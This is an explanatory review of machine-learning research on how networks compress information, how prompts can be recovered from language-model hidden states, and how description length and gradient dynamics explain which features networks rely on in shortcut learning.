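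Post-training raised preference information but barely changed I(X;Z), which suggests that post-training changes what the representations distinguish without compressing them much further. The increase was consistent in Meta's Llama models but appeared in only the latest generation of Google's Gemma models tested, Gemma 3.

These correlations can't show that compression makes a model better. Models from the same developer share data and methods, so 47 models from six families are far fewer than 47 independent cases, and a better training recipe could improve both the ratio and the scores. The correlations for preference information are further complicated because, as Conklin and colleagues acknowledge, the preferred answer in their data is often the more correct one. A model that represents correctness well will therefore score high on both this measure and benchmarks of mathematics and factual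 knowledge. On the benchmark for following precise instructions, the ratio had no predictive value (a correlation of 0.07), while preference information had a correlation of 0.39.

### What the falling curve leaves open

The main estimates use 10,000 samples of web text, each at most 512 tokens long, and labels of at most four tokens. Any information the states hold about earlier text is counted as unexplained. Four-token labels are already so sparse that the estimates for some models fall on the impossible side of the bound. The curves kept roughly the same shape with half as many reference points, with two other sets of text, and with equal weight for every label. The equal-weight check matters for rare tokens because the standard formula weights each token by its frequency. However, it still averages over thousands of rare tokens, so it does not show what happened to any particular one.

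The bound is also a simplification. For a given body of text, the best possible representation may need more information about the preceding text than it provides about the following text, in which case no model could reach a ratio of 1. The bound also may not hold when X is a short label, such as the current token alone. It relies on the data processing inequality, which requires Z to depend on the text only through X. A hidden state depends on the whole preceding passage, so it could carry more information about Y than about the current token.

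Short labels also make it hard to interpret a fall in I(X;Z) as forgetting. In the example with four reference points, suppose the model learns during training to represent the word "bank" differently in every context, and likewise for other words. The states of each token now spread over all four points, so H(Z|X=x) rises to 1 and the estimated information about the token falls to zero. Yet the states may have lost no information and gained some about context. This is compatible with the results for the models, since those with better benchmark scores had proportionally less of their representation devoted to the current token and more to the tokens around it.

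### Why two prompts almost never share a state

A toy model with a single weight w illustrates the idea behind the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues. Suppose one prompt produces the state w and another produces w². The two states are equal only if w is 0 or 1, and a weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being exactly 0 or 1.

In a real model, the squared distance between the final-token states of two prompts is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that it equals a power series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a line has no area. A single setting of the weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one in which an attention head copies information from the first token where the prompts differ to the final position. Random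 initial weights therefore give the two prompts different states with probability one. A training step cannot map a region of weights that has volume into a set that has none, so the probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of steps. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so this holds for all pairs at once.

The proof covers models that read from left to right, use smooth activation functions, start from continuously distributed random weights and take training steps of limited size. A designer could still force a collision, for instance by giving two tokens identical starting vectors. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. Von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that it excludes common practices such as gradient clipping and low-precision training.

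Tests on actual models are therefore also needed. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from ordinary text and code and compared the final-token states of all 5 billion or so pairs. They found no collisions in any model or layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared the resulting states. This gave more than 343 billion pairs each for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, and none collided.

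### Recovering a prompt from its hidden states

SIPIT, the recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with more than an hour for trying candidates in random order.

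*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* tests a slower method. For each position, it adjusts an artificial token vector in small steps until the model's state is close to the target, then checks the nearest real tokens. On ten-token passages of web text, the method recovered 67 per cent of passages exactly when it checked up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5 per cent with up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many steps. Most of the original errors were therefore near misses in the search, and the model's states still contained the information needed to recover the text. SIPIT recovered every passage in a shared set of 100.

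The method failed most often on "the", the comma, "and" and "of". The vectors for such common tokens lie close together, so a small error leads to the wrong token. The vectors for names, technical terms and digits are well separated, and the method nearly always recovers these tokens correctly. This is mildly encouraging for rare cues, since an unusual word in a prompt is easier to recover than a common one. However, the study covers only GPT-2 Small and very short English passages.

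### One-to-one does not mean usable

Suppose two equally likely prompts, one with a warning and one without, lead to states that differ only in one number, by one millionth. An exact reading of that number would reveal which prompt the model received, which is 1 bit of information. If the reading instead had normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one thousandth, the best guess would be right 50.02 per cent of the time, and the reading would provide about 0.0000002 bits. Reaching 98 per cent accuracy would require averaging about 16 million independent readings.

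The theorems have the same limit. SIPIT is guaranteed to work if the error in each state is less than half the smallest gap between the states of competing tokens. Von Strauss proved that half the smallest gap is exactly how much disturbance a set of distinct states can always withstand. In the example, this tolerance is half a millionth, and the noise is 2,000 times larger.

Rounding inside a computer has a similar effect. In bfloat16, a number format common in language models, neighbouring values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so 1 and 1.000001 become the same number. But real states consist of thousands of numbers, and the states for two prompts usually differ in enough of them to stay distinct after rounding. Von Strauss found no collisions among the states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at normal precision or after rounding them to 8 bits per number, but found 1,713 colliding pairs after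 rounding them to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in 4-bit models, but they had rounded the weights, not the states.

Some prompts produce nearly identical final states even without such coarse rounding. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, repeating the last token of a sequence once more changes the final state by an amount that shrinks toward zero as the sequence gets longer, eventually falling below machine precision.

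Noise can hide text that would otherwise be easy to recover. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, reports a decoder that exactly recovered 94 per cent of text passages from GPT-2's hidden states without added noise. It recovered none after Bell added random noise, with the largest amounts in the coordinates that least affect the next-token prediction. However, none of the 1,536 forms of noise tested preserved both moderately good predictions and moderate privacy against an attacker who took the form of the noise into account.

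A decoder can also fail to recover the input when there is no noise. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained a decoder to reconstruct a whole 512-token input from only the last token's final-layer state. For a small transformer trained on next-token prediction, the decoder got 5.0 per cent of the tokens right, hardly more than the 4.7 per cent for an untrained one. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, reached 33.5 per cent. By the theorem, the next-token model's last state almost certainly identifies its input too. Badger therefore calls a model invertible only if finding its inverse is computationally feasible, which here means about 24 hours on a modern graphics processor.

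Badger's explanation is that predicting the next token usually takes only a few earlier ones, so training doesn't reward the model for keeping a readable copy of the whole input in its last state. A transformer can also attend to the states of earlier tokens, where the information may be much easier to read. SIPIT succeeds partly because it has all of those states and partly because it can rerun the model on every candidate token.

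The distinction also explains why the two papers are consistent. If the states identify the full preceding text, the true ratio for that text stays constant throughout training, as the true mutual information did in the small tanh networks. Conklin and colleagues see a change because their estimator is insensitive to small differences between states. For a model with 4,096 numbers per state, a shift of one millionth in the angle measure changes the weight on a reference point by only about 0.02 per cent. They observe that training rearranges the large differences, which later layers or a simple probe can most easily use.

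In this debate, "compression" can also mean that a model retains only part of its training data. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an essay about the paper, Conklin notes that training reduces tens of terabytes of text to gigabytes of weights, so a model can't store everything it was trained on. A model may retain almost nothing of a web page from its training data and still hold every word of that page when a user pastes it into a prompt.

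### What reaches the answer

Since a model can retain far more than it uses, whether it keeps a cue may depend on the question it is asked. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked for a one-word answer on whether an object was in a picture, and also trained probes to read facts about objects the question did not mention.

They compared three kinds of representation. The first was the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The second came from a "tuned lens", a trained transformation that turns the residual stream at each layer into the scores the model would give possible next tokens if it stopped there. The third was the model's actual final scores. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the linear probes gave these results:

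| What the probe reads | Detects an unmentioned person | Average error in the number of background objects |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 2.00 |
| Residual stream, best layer | 94% | 0.60 |
| Lens scores for the top two answers, all layers | 75% | 1.13 |
| Final scores for the top two answers | 50% | 1.78 |
| About 70 highest final scores | 73% | 1.27 |
| Several hundred highest final scores | 92% | 0.84 |

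The two scores that determine the answer did not indicate whether a person was in the picture, but the scores of hundreds of tokens that the model was very unlikely to output clearly did. Accuracy again depended on the classifier used. A small convolutional network detected the person from the lens scores with 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for the linear probe.

Fedzechkina and colleagues say the residual stream retains everything about the scene, which slightly overstates the evidence. Linear probes for the colour, shape, material and size of background objects were 65 to 87 per cent accurate at Qwen's best layer, compared with 50 per cent by chance. However, a linear probe's imperfect accuracy doesn't prove that the information was missing. Probes on the top two final scores performed at chance for all four properties.

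This suggests that a cue nobody asked about is present in the model's states but unused. If the question is whether there is a bicycle in the road, the states can clearly indicate a person lying next to it while the answer is just "yes". Someone monitoring only the answer would miss the person, but access to the states could reveal them. Access to a few scores is a poor substitute. Many commercial services reveal only the top 20 scores for each query, and with that restriction the best probe for Qwen detected people with 58 per cent accuracy. The one-word format accounts for part of the loss, since a model free to describe the road might well mention the person.

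The evidence is weaker for rare cues. Fedzechkina and colleagues chose people as the unmentioned category because about half of the photographs contain a person, and the other categories were much less frequent. People, colours and shapes are also useful for a vision model to compute because they are relevant to many questions. The model may never have computed a danger that follows only from a combination of details, even if every detail is readable. Similarly, with text, SIPIT could return each word of a maintenance log exactly, but somebody would still have to work out that two entries, pages apart, mean that the valve is open.

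## Can description length predict which feature a network will rely on?

Whether a network infers that the valve is open depends partly on how much it would have to learn first. Minimum description length, a principle Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, measures this by adding the bits needed to describe the model to the bits needed to describe the data using the model. A rule that takes many bits to state reduces the total only if there is enough data for the rule to save more bits than it adds.

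### Two ways to send labels

Suppose Alice has the 60,000 training pictures of the MNIST digits with their labels, and Bob has only the pictures. Without a model, Alice needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits to send Bob each label, and about 199,000 bits to send them all. A trained network would reduce this total, because the number of bits for each label would equal the network's loss on it, but Bob doesn't have the network.

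In a two-part code, Alice sends the network first and then the labels:

total = bits for the model + sum over examples of −log₂ p(label given input)

This works badly if Alice writes out each weight in the usual 32 bits. Blier and Ollivier (2018) point out in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that a million weights would then take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as sending the CIFAR-10 labels with no model. Methods that shrink networks to fit on phones help, but the shrunken networks Blier and Ollivier cite still take at least twice as many bits as the MNIST labels sent without a model, and 83 times as many as the CIFAR-10 labels.

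The prequential code sends the labels without sending the network's weights. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a network, its random starting weights and a training procedure. Alice sends the first few labels without a model, and both of them train identical copies of the network on those labels. They use the copies to encode and decode the next batch, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. Bob can then train the same final network as Alice. With this method, Blier and Ollivier needed 4,100 bits for the MNIST labels, 2 per cent of the number needed without a model, and 45,300 bits for CIFAR-10, or 27 per cent.

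The length of a prequential code depends on how quickly the network learns. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the network's loss is 1 bit for each of the first 1,000 examples, 0.5 bits for each of the next 1,000, and 0.1 bits for each one after that. Alice sends 900 + 400 = 1,300 more bits than she would if she used the final network throughout. If the network needed ten times as many examples at each stage, this excess would be 13,000 bits. Researchers use the excess as an estimate of the final model's description length, so a "simple" model in this sense is one that the network learns from few examples.

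Finzi and colleagues consider this subtraction useful for crude estimates but not rigorous. One difficulty is that every bit Alice sends encodes a label, so no part of the message describes the model. Yang and colleagues have since given the idea a firmer basis by proving that, on average, the excess over the final network's loss on its training labels is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, in a code that gives short descriptions to weights that training often produces. The proof requires a network that fits its training labels well but has not memorised them so thoroughly that the labels could be recovered from the weights alone.

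### When a more expensive rule pays for itself

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the two-part total to predict which of several features a network will rely on. Let L be the number of bits needed to state a model, N the number of training examples, and D the model's excess loss per example, compared with the best possible predictor. Unavoidable noise in the labels costs every model the same, so the comparison depends only on

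L + N × D

Now take a cheap model with values L₁ and D₁ and a more expensive but more accurate one with L₂ and D₂. The expensive model has the smaller total when L₂ + N × D₂ < L₁ + N × D₁, which rearranges to

N > (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂)

The switch comes when the number of examples exceeds the difference in model cost divided by the bits saved per example.

In the earlier coin-and-cue example, the label equals a coin toss except when a rare cue reverses it. If the cue appears in one of every 10,000 examples, a predictor that ignores it has an excess loss of 0.00147 bits per example. If stating the cue's rule takes 10,000 bits, including the rule shortens the total description only after about 6.8 million examples. If the cue appears in one of every ten examples, this takes only about 21,300. Rarity therefore delays learning here, unlike under the exact information bottleneck, which didn't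 count the bits needed to describe the encoder.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give the general relation: a rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs improves the average loss by about πΔ. The number of occurrences needed is therefore the cost divided by Δ, and Δ depends on what the network would have predicted without the cue:

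| Frequency and effect of the cue | Bits saved per example | Examples needed | Examples containing the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10, reverses the coin | 0.469 | 21,300 | 2,130 |
| 1 in 10,000, reverses the coin | 0.00147 | 6.8 million | 680 |
| 1 in 10,000, settles a label that is otherwise random | 0.0001 | 100 million | 10,000 |

The rarer reversing cue needs more examples in total than the more common one, but fewer that contain the cue. A predictor that ignores it gives the usual answer a probability close to 1, so each exception takes about 14.7 bits to encode, compared with 4.7 bits when exceptions are common. In the last row, the predictor gives no answer a high probability, and the cue saves only 1 bit each time it appears. The account therefore favours rare cues that contradict a high-probability answer over equally rare cues that settle an uncertain one.

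The formula uses averages, so it becomes unreliable when the cue has appeared only a few times. Donoway and colleagues note that a pretrained model may already contain the right rule among a small set of candidates. Picking one of 1,024 candidates would take 10 bits instead of 10,000, and the formula would place the switch at about 6,800 examples. By then the cue would have appeared 0.68 times on average, and a network cannot learn what the cue means from examples that don't include it.

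### Coloured digits and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the formula on a task that let them control how predictive and how complicated each feature was. The network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. Each picture belonged to one of two "environments", which stand for different sources of data. In the first, pictures labelled as low digits were green and those labelled as high digits were red, and in the second the colours were reversed. In some experiments, the rightmost column of pixels also held a watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels. Each environment had its own bank of random patterns, so a network could recognise the environment by memorising them.

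Two scenarios put the digit's shape in opposite positions:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pictures from each environment | 75% and 25% | 50% and 50% |
| Best accuracy from colour alone | 75% | 50% |
| Best accuracy from shape alone | 100% | 85% |
| Best accuracy from watermark and colour together | no watermarks | 100% |
| Predicted change as data grows | from colour to shape | from shape to watermark and colour |

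In scenario A, colour is a shortcut, an easily learned feature that predicts the training labels but fails when conditions change. Shape is the core feature, which determines the right answer even when conditions change. The best predictor that uses only colour has a loss of 0.81 bits per example, while the best one that uses shape has zero loss. Each additional 1,000 bits needed to describe shape should therefore delay the switch from colour to shape by about 1,230 examples.

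In scenario B, Marty and colleagues flipped 15 per cent of the labels, so that shape alone left a loss of 0.61 bits. Colour alone did not help predict the label because the environments were balanced, and neither did the watermark alone. Colour and watermark together gave the label exactly, but each environment had 50 watermarks, so the network had to memorise 100 patterns to use the combination.

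To estimate a feature's description length, Marty and colleagues shuffled all the other features, so that only this one still predicted the label, and trained networks on increasing amounts of the shuffled data. They calculated the description length from the networks' excess loss as the amount of data increased. They also counted partly trained networks as candidates, such as one that had learned only the crude outlines of the digits. For each N, they predicted that networks would rely on the feature used by the candidate with the smallest total description length. They then trained new networks on the original, unshuffled data and looked at which features these relied on. All the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units.

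They measured reliance in two ways. The first was accuracy on test sets in which only one feature predicted the label. The second was the drop in accuracy when they shuffled one feature across the test pictures and left the rest alone. If shuffling the colours lowers a network's accuracy more than shuffling the shapes, the network relies more on colour. The observed switch point was the number of training examples at which the drop from shuffling one feature became larger than the drop from shuffling the other.

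In both scenarios, networks switched features where the formula predicted. Marty and colleagues then varied the difficulty of the task. Networks gave up colour sooner in scenario A when it was less reliable, and gave up shape sooner in scenario B when the digit labels were noisier. They relied on shape for longer when the watermark bank was larger. Across these settings, the correlation between predicted and observed switch points was 0.976. The points also lay close to the line of exact agreement, so the predictions were not all wrong by the same factor, which a high correlation alone would not rule out.

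### Why more data can make a network less robust

More data is the usual remedy for shortcuts, and it works in scenario A. In scenario B, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data and then fell. Training rewards a network for predicting the recorded labels, 15 per cent of which were wrong. Colour followed the recorded label even when it was wrong, so a network that recognised the environment could predict the wrong labels too. This saves 0.61 bits on every example, so with enough examples the total saving must exceed any fixed number of bits needed to memorise the watermarks. The resulting network is more accurate on the training sources but may fail on pictures from a source with new watermarks.

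Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the amount of data can protect the core feature in such cases. But the same limit would favour colour in scenario A, so an engineer would need to know whether the competing feature has a shorter or longer description than the core one. They also suggest that pretraining shortens the description of complicated core features, so that a network can use them with less data. By the same reasoning, pretraining could also shorten the description of the watermarks, and the second switch would then happen with less data.

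### How circular is the prediction?

The cost of a feature in this experiment came from the same kind of network whose choice it was supposed to predict. "Networks prefer simple features" then comes close to saying that networks prefer the features they learn quickly. A short calculation shows how close. Let ℓ(n) be the loss of a network that has learned a single feature from n examples. A candidate that stops learning after t examples has the total

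[ℓ(1) + … + ℓ(t) − t × ℓ(t)] + N × ℓ(t)

The bracket is the description length of the model, and the last term is the description length of the labels. If the loss falls steadily with more examples, the total is smallest at t = N, where it equals ℓ(1) + … + ℓ(N). Assuming that a network has the same loss on the original data as on the shuffled data, the theory needs no separate measure of simplicity and predicts that the network will rely on whichever feature produces the smaller total loss over the first N examples when learned alone.

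The prediction could still have failed, because Marty and colleagues measured how fast networks learn each feature in isolation and predicted what happens when the features compete. A strong shortcut might have kept the network from learning shape at all. Adding up the loss also gives a different answer from comparing the losses at N. After 1,000 examples, one of Blier and Ollivier's CIFAR-10 networks needed fewer bits per label than encoding the labels without a model, but because of its poor start, its running total became the lower one only after 5,000. The theory therefore implies that a network keeps using a shortcut for some time after the alternative, learned alone, would have the lower loss. Testing this delay directly would show how much description length adds to predictions based on learning speed.

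Two earlier studies also measured features separately before predicting whether a network would use them. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to classify sequences of ten numbers. In the training data, the number 2 usually appeared alongside the feature that determined the label, so the network could use it as a shortcut. When the determining feature was the presence of the number 1, with a prequential description length of 290 bits, the network stopped making errors once one example in 1,000 contradicted the shortcut. When it was "the first number equals the last", with a length of about 398,000 bits, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut. Lovering and colleagues found the same relationship in language models, including BERT and GPT-2, trained to judge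 whether sentences are grammatical.

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Cruz, Pona and colleagues extended this to training by reward. They rewarded GPT-2 for writing positive text if a prompt contained a target feature and negative text otherwise. In three tasks, each with a target feature harder to extract than the last, GPT-2 did well on new counterexamples to the shortcut only once counterexamples made up 1, 5 and 50 per cent of the training prompts, respectively. In the hardest task, when counterexamples were common, the reward dropped sharply on prompts that had both the target feature and the shortcut. Cruz and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 had learned to behave as if the target feature never occurred, because few training prompts still contained it.

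These results make the relationship more credible, but the measure still depends on the learner. Lovering and colleagues also trained networks of the same kind to measure each feature, and the measure includes the effects of poor learning. The 398,000 bits are roughly twice the number needed to send the 200,000 yes-or-no labels without a model, because the classifiers overfitted when they had little data. Donoway and colleagues show that changing the training procedure can change the measured amount of learning, even with the same starting network and data. A feature therefore doesn't have a single description length that applies to every network.

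### Simple features fill more of the weight space

A less circular measure of simplicity is the size of the smallest network that can learn a feature. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained three types of network on pictures of simple objects in which colour, size, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on pictures where these features disagreed. All three classified the pictures overwhelmingly by colour. ResNet20, a convolutional network, also responded to size, less to shape and least to orientation.

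Scimeca and colleagues then looked for the narrowest version of ResNet20 that could fit the labels for each feature with less than 1 per cent error. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The network favoured the features in the same order, starting with colour. Four features would match that order by chance one time in 24, but the test gives only a ranking and doesn't measure how much data would reverse it. On photographs of faces, the networks generally favoured ethnicity over gender and age, but Scimeca and colleagues measured complexity only for the simple objects.

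They explain the preference by the number of weight settings that use each feature. Earlier theoretical work suggests that the probability that random weights produce a particular function is at most about 2^(−aK + b), where K is the length of the shortest program that computes the function, and a and b are constants. With a = 1, each additional 10 bits of complexity lowers this limit by a factor of 1,024. Many more settings should then use colour than orientation, so training should be more likely to find a setting that uses colour.

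To test this, Scimeca and colleagues took networks that relied on a known feature, shifted their weights in random directions and retrained them on the ambiguous pictures. Colour networks returned to colour even after large shifts, while the others increasingly switched to colour. Colour networks withstood the largest shifts, followed by shape, size and orientation networks, so shape and size had changed places. The researchers also connected a colour network to an orientation network by a path of weight settings that all fitted the training data. Most networks along the path relied on colour, and the switch to orientation came only near the orientation end.

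Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, link this kind of abundance to description length. They construct a two-part code in which the length of a function's description is

log₂(volume of all weight settings / volume of settings that come close enough to the function)

A function that fills 1/1,024 of the space takes 10 bits. In this code, the more of the space a function fills, the shorter its description. Urdshals and colleagues also prove that the description length of an accurate model grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, because more data justify stating the weights more precisely. The crossover formula uses a fixed length, which is a simplification, although a logarithm grows slowly compared with the number of bits saved, which is proportional to N. Volume alone can't determine what training will find, because gradient descent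 moves step by step from small starting weights and does not pick settings at random from the whole space.

### Does training minimise description length at all?

The crossover formula assumes that networks behave as if they minimised the two-part total, although ordinary training minimises only the loss. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this assumption in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, which studied small recurrent networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time. They started with networks that already perfectly predicted simple artificial languages, such as strings of correctly matched brackets, and continued to optimise those networks under different objectives.

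For the brackets, the perfect network took 113 bits to describe. A search that minimised description length together with the loss kept it at 113 bits, with a test loss within 0.1 per cent of the optimum. With no penalty on the weights, the search moved to a network of 353 bits whose test loss was 15 per cent above the optimum. With the common penalty on the squares of the weights, the network grew to 1,140 bits and its test loss was 11 per cent above the optimum. Both networks gave zero probability to some symbol that the language allows. When Abudy and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent, which can't minimise their measure of description length directly, training again moved away from the perfect networks and raised the test loss.

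The results of Abudy and colleagues and of Marty and colleagues are compatible because the two groups measured description length differently. Abudy and colleagues counted the bits needed to write down the network's structure and its weights, with each weight expressed as a fraction, so 1/10 is simpler than 1117/50,000. Nothing in gradient descent favours simple fractions. Marty and colleagues defined simplicity by what their network learned quickly, which makes agreement with the network's behaviour much more likely. Their result supports using description length to summarise what a network tends to learn, but not the stronger claim that training searches for the shortest description in any code.

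The stronger claim is better supported when a language model learns from examples in its prompt. Each prediction then depends only on the preceding text, as in the prequential code. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the next-token loss used to train such models is equivalent to a prequential code length. Minimising this loss therefore reduces both the training error and the complexity of the model implicitly learned from the prompt.

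### Mixed features and whole-network measures

Marty and colleagues' candidates each used a separate set of features, so the theory predicted an abrupt change from one to the other. The trained networks shifted gradually, and near the switch point they probably used part of the new feature while still relying partly on the old one. In realistic tasks, dozens of features may each contribute a little, and a network may never have a dominant one. The method also requires researchers to know the competing features in advance and to be able to shuffle each separately. It takes a lot of computation because each point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch, which is why Marty and colleagues used small networks and 32-by-32-pixel images.

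Yang and colleagues avoid having to list features by measuring the network as a whole. They link description length to the information bottleneck and use the prequential excess to derive a guarantee on test error. In 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the excess had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance. An existing estimate of the information stored in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in errors. In 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the excess again had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the gap.

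But a single number for the whole network does not show which features it uses, and a network can rely on a shortcut and still have a small generalisation gap. In scenario A, a network that relied only on colour would learn its rule quickly and have a small excess. It would be right about 75 per cent of the time on both the training pictures and new pictures from the same sources, so the gap would be close to zero. If the proportions of the two environments were reversed, the same network would get three-quarters of the pictures wrong.

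## When several features would do, which are ignored, and are they erased?

The digit classifier that relied on colour had learned a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many such failures under that name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Image classifiers missed cows on a beach because the cows in their training pictures stood on grass. A pneumonia detector worked on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from others. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to use the hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

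Their toy example shows why ordinary testing does not catch the problem. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort them perfectly: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Testing on new pictures made in the same way cannot show which rule a network learned. A fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy dropped to chance when the objects' positions changed. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, so the choice of feature depends on the network as well as the data.

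Most controlled experiments on which features a network uses when several would do date from 2020 to 2024 and used small networks. Tests on language and vision-language models mostly followed in 2025 and 2026.

### Simple features against better ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs. A linear feature needs one, while a "five-slab" feature needs four because the two classes alternate across five bands. Each example had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, and any one of the 50 was enough to determine the label.

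Shah and colleagues used the same kind of shuffling test as in the coloured-digit experiment to find out which features a trained network used. When they shuffled the linear feature, the network ranked positive examples above negative ones no better than chance. Shuffling all 49 slab features left the ranking perfect and the output scores almost unchanged, and the result was the same with 249 slab features. The slabs were not too hard to learn, because networks trained without the linear feature learned them and reached 100 per cent accuracy.

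The result was the same with images that showed either a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could classify the photographs alone with 95.4 per cent accuracy.

The information bottleneck can't predict this preference, because an encoder that stores only the label scores the same whichever feature it gets the label from. Description length fits better, since the shortest rule already predicts every label and adding a second wouldn't shorten the description any further.

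Shah and colleagues then made the simple, linear feature less reliable. It no longer indicated the label in a tenth of the examples, so it allowed at most 95 per cent accuracy, while each of the other features, now with seven slabs, still allowed 100 per cent. Fully connected networks still relied only on the linear feature and got about 95 per cent of new examples right. They got 98 to 99.9 per cent of the training examples right, so they had evidently memorised many of the exceptions.

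This result fits poorly with the information bottleneck, whose optimum keeps everything that predicts the label. It is harder to tell whether the result fits description length. The linear feature leaves one bit unresolved in a tenth of the examples, so a slab feature would save 0.1 bits per example, or 1,000 bits over 10,000 examples. Networks trained on the slabs alone reached perfect accuracy with the same amount of data, so a comparison of final losses favours the slabs. But the crossover formula of Marty and colleagues also counts the bits needed to learn a feature, and including them could still favour the linear feature.

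Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a more general result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. If the features are independent within each class, and exactly one separates the classes with a single cut, training that converges produces a network that relies on that feature alone, however many non-linear features could also separate the classes. They found a similar pattern in networks trained on real photographs. The outputs of these networks depended on only a few directions in the input, although a second network could classify the photographs accurately from the remaining directions. The proof does not cover deeper networks.

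### Making a feature easier to extract

Simplicity is only one reason a network may favour a feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) and its availability (how easily a network can extract it).

Each example had two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of the core number matched the label 90 per cent of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matched it no more often than that. Each number was multiplied by a scale factor and spread over 100 inputs along a random direction, and the two patterns were then added. Increasing the shortcut's scale factor made the shortcut more available but no more informative about the label.

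Even the best possible classifier would give a predictive shortcut some weight, so Hermann and colleagues measured a network's bias as its reliance on the shortcut minus that classifier's. Linear networks were nearly unbiased. A single hidden layer with ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias, and deeper networks had a larger one. When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core feature, non-linear networks over-relied on it even though its predictions were right only 85 per cent of the time. In an approximate mathematical analysis of wide two-layer networks, the bias also appeared with ReLU units but not with linear ones.

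In pictures, size had a similar effect. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, and ResNet-18 relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels. If one shape was large enough, the network could rely on it more even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. This may be why classifiers often rely on backgrounds, and it suggests that they would rely less on a small roadside warning sign than on larger features.

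Both compression accounts struggle to explain these experiments. Multiplying a feature by 64 does not change its mutual information with anything, so the information bottleneck predicts no effect. A code that writes out the network's rule would need only about 6 extra bits to undo the factor. Across the 3,200 training examples, a feature whose sign is right 90 per cent of the time saves about 450 bits over one whose sign is right 85 per cent of the time, so such a code should favour the core feature. Description length could explain the bias only if it depends on how quickly the network learns each feature, as in the work of Marty and colleagues.

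### How one feature starves another

Gradient starvation is a proposed mechanism for these preferences. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) extended it more generally to strong features slowing the learning of weak ones.

The mechanism follows from the cross-entropy loss. If the network gives the right answer a probability p, the example changes the weights by an amount proportional to 1 − p. With two classes, p starts at about 0.5. The network learns the easy feature first, which raises p to, say, 0.99 and reduces 1 − p from 0.5 to 0.01. This factor scales the updates for every feature in the example, so the updates for a harder feature that the network has barely begun to learn shrink to one-fiftieth of their original size. The network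 then almost stops learning the harder feature, although that feature predicts the label just as well.

Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated this with two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary, but a penalty on large output scores did. This supports the proposed mechanism, because the penalty keeps the scores from growing so large that learning stops.

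In their formal definition, s₁ is the strength of feature 1 and z₂ is the trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

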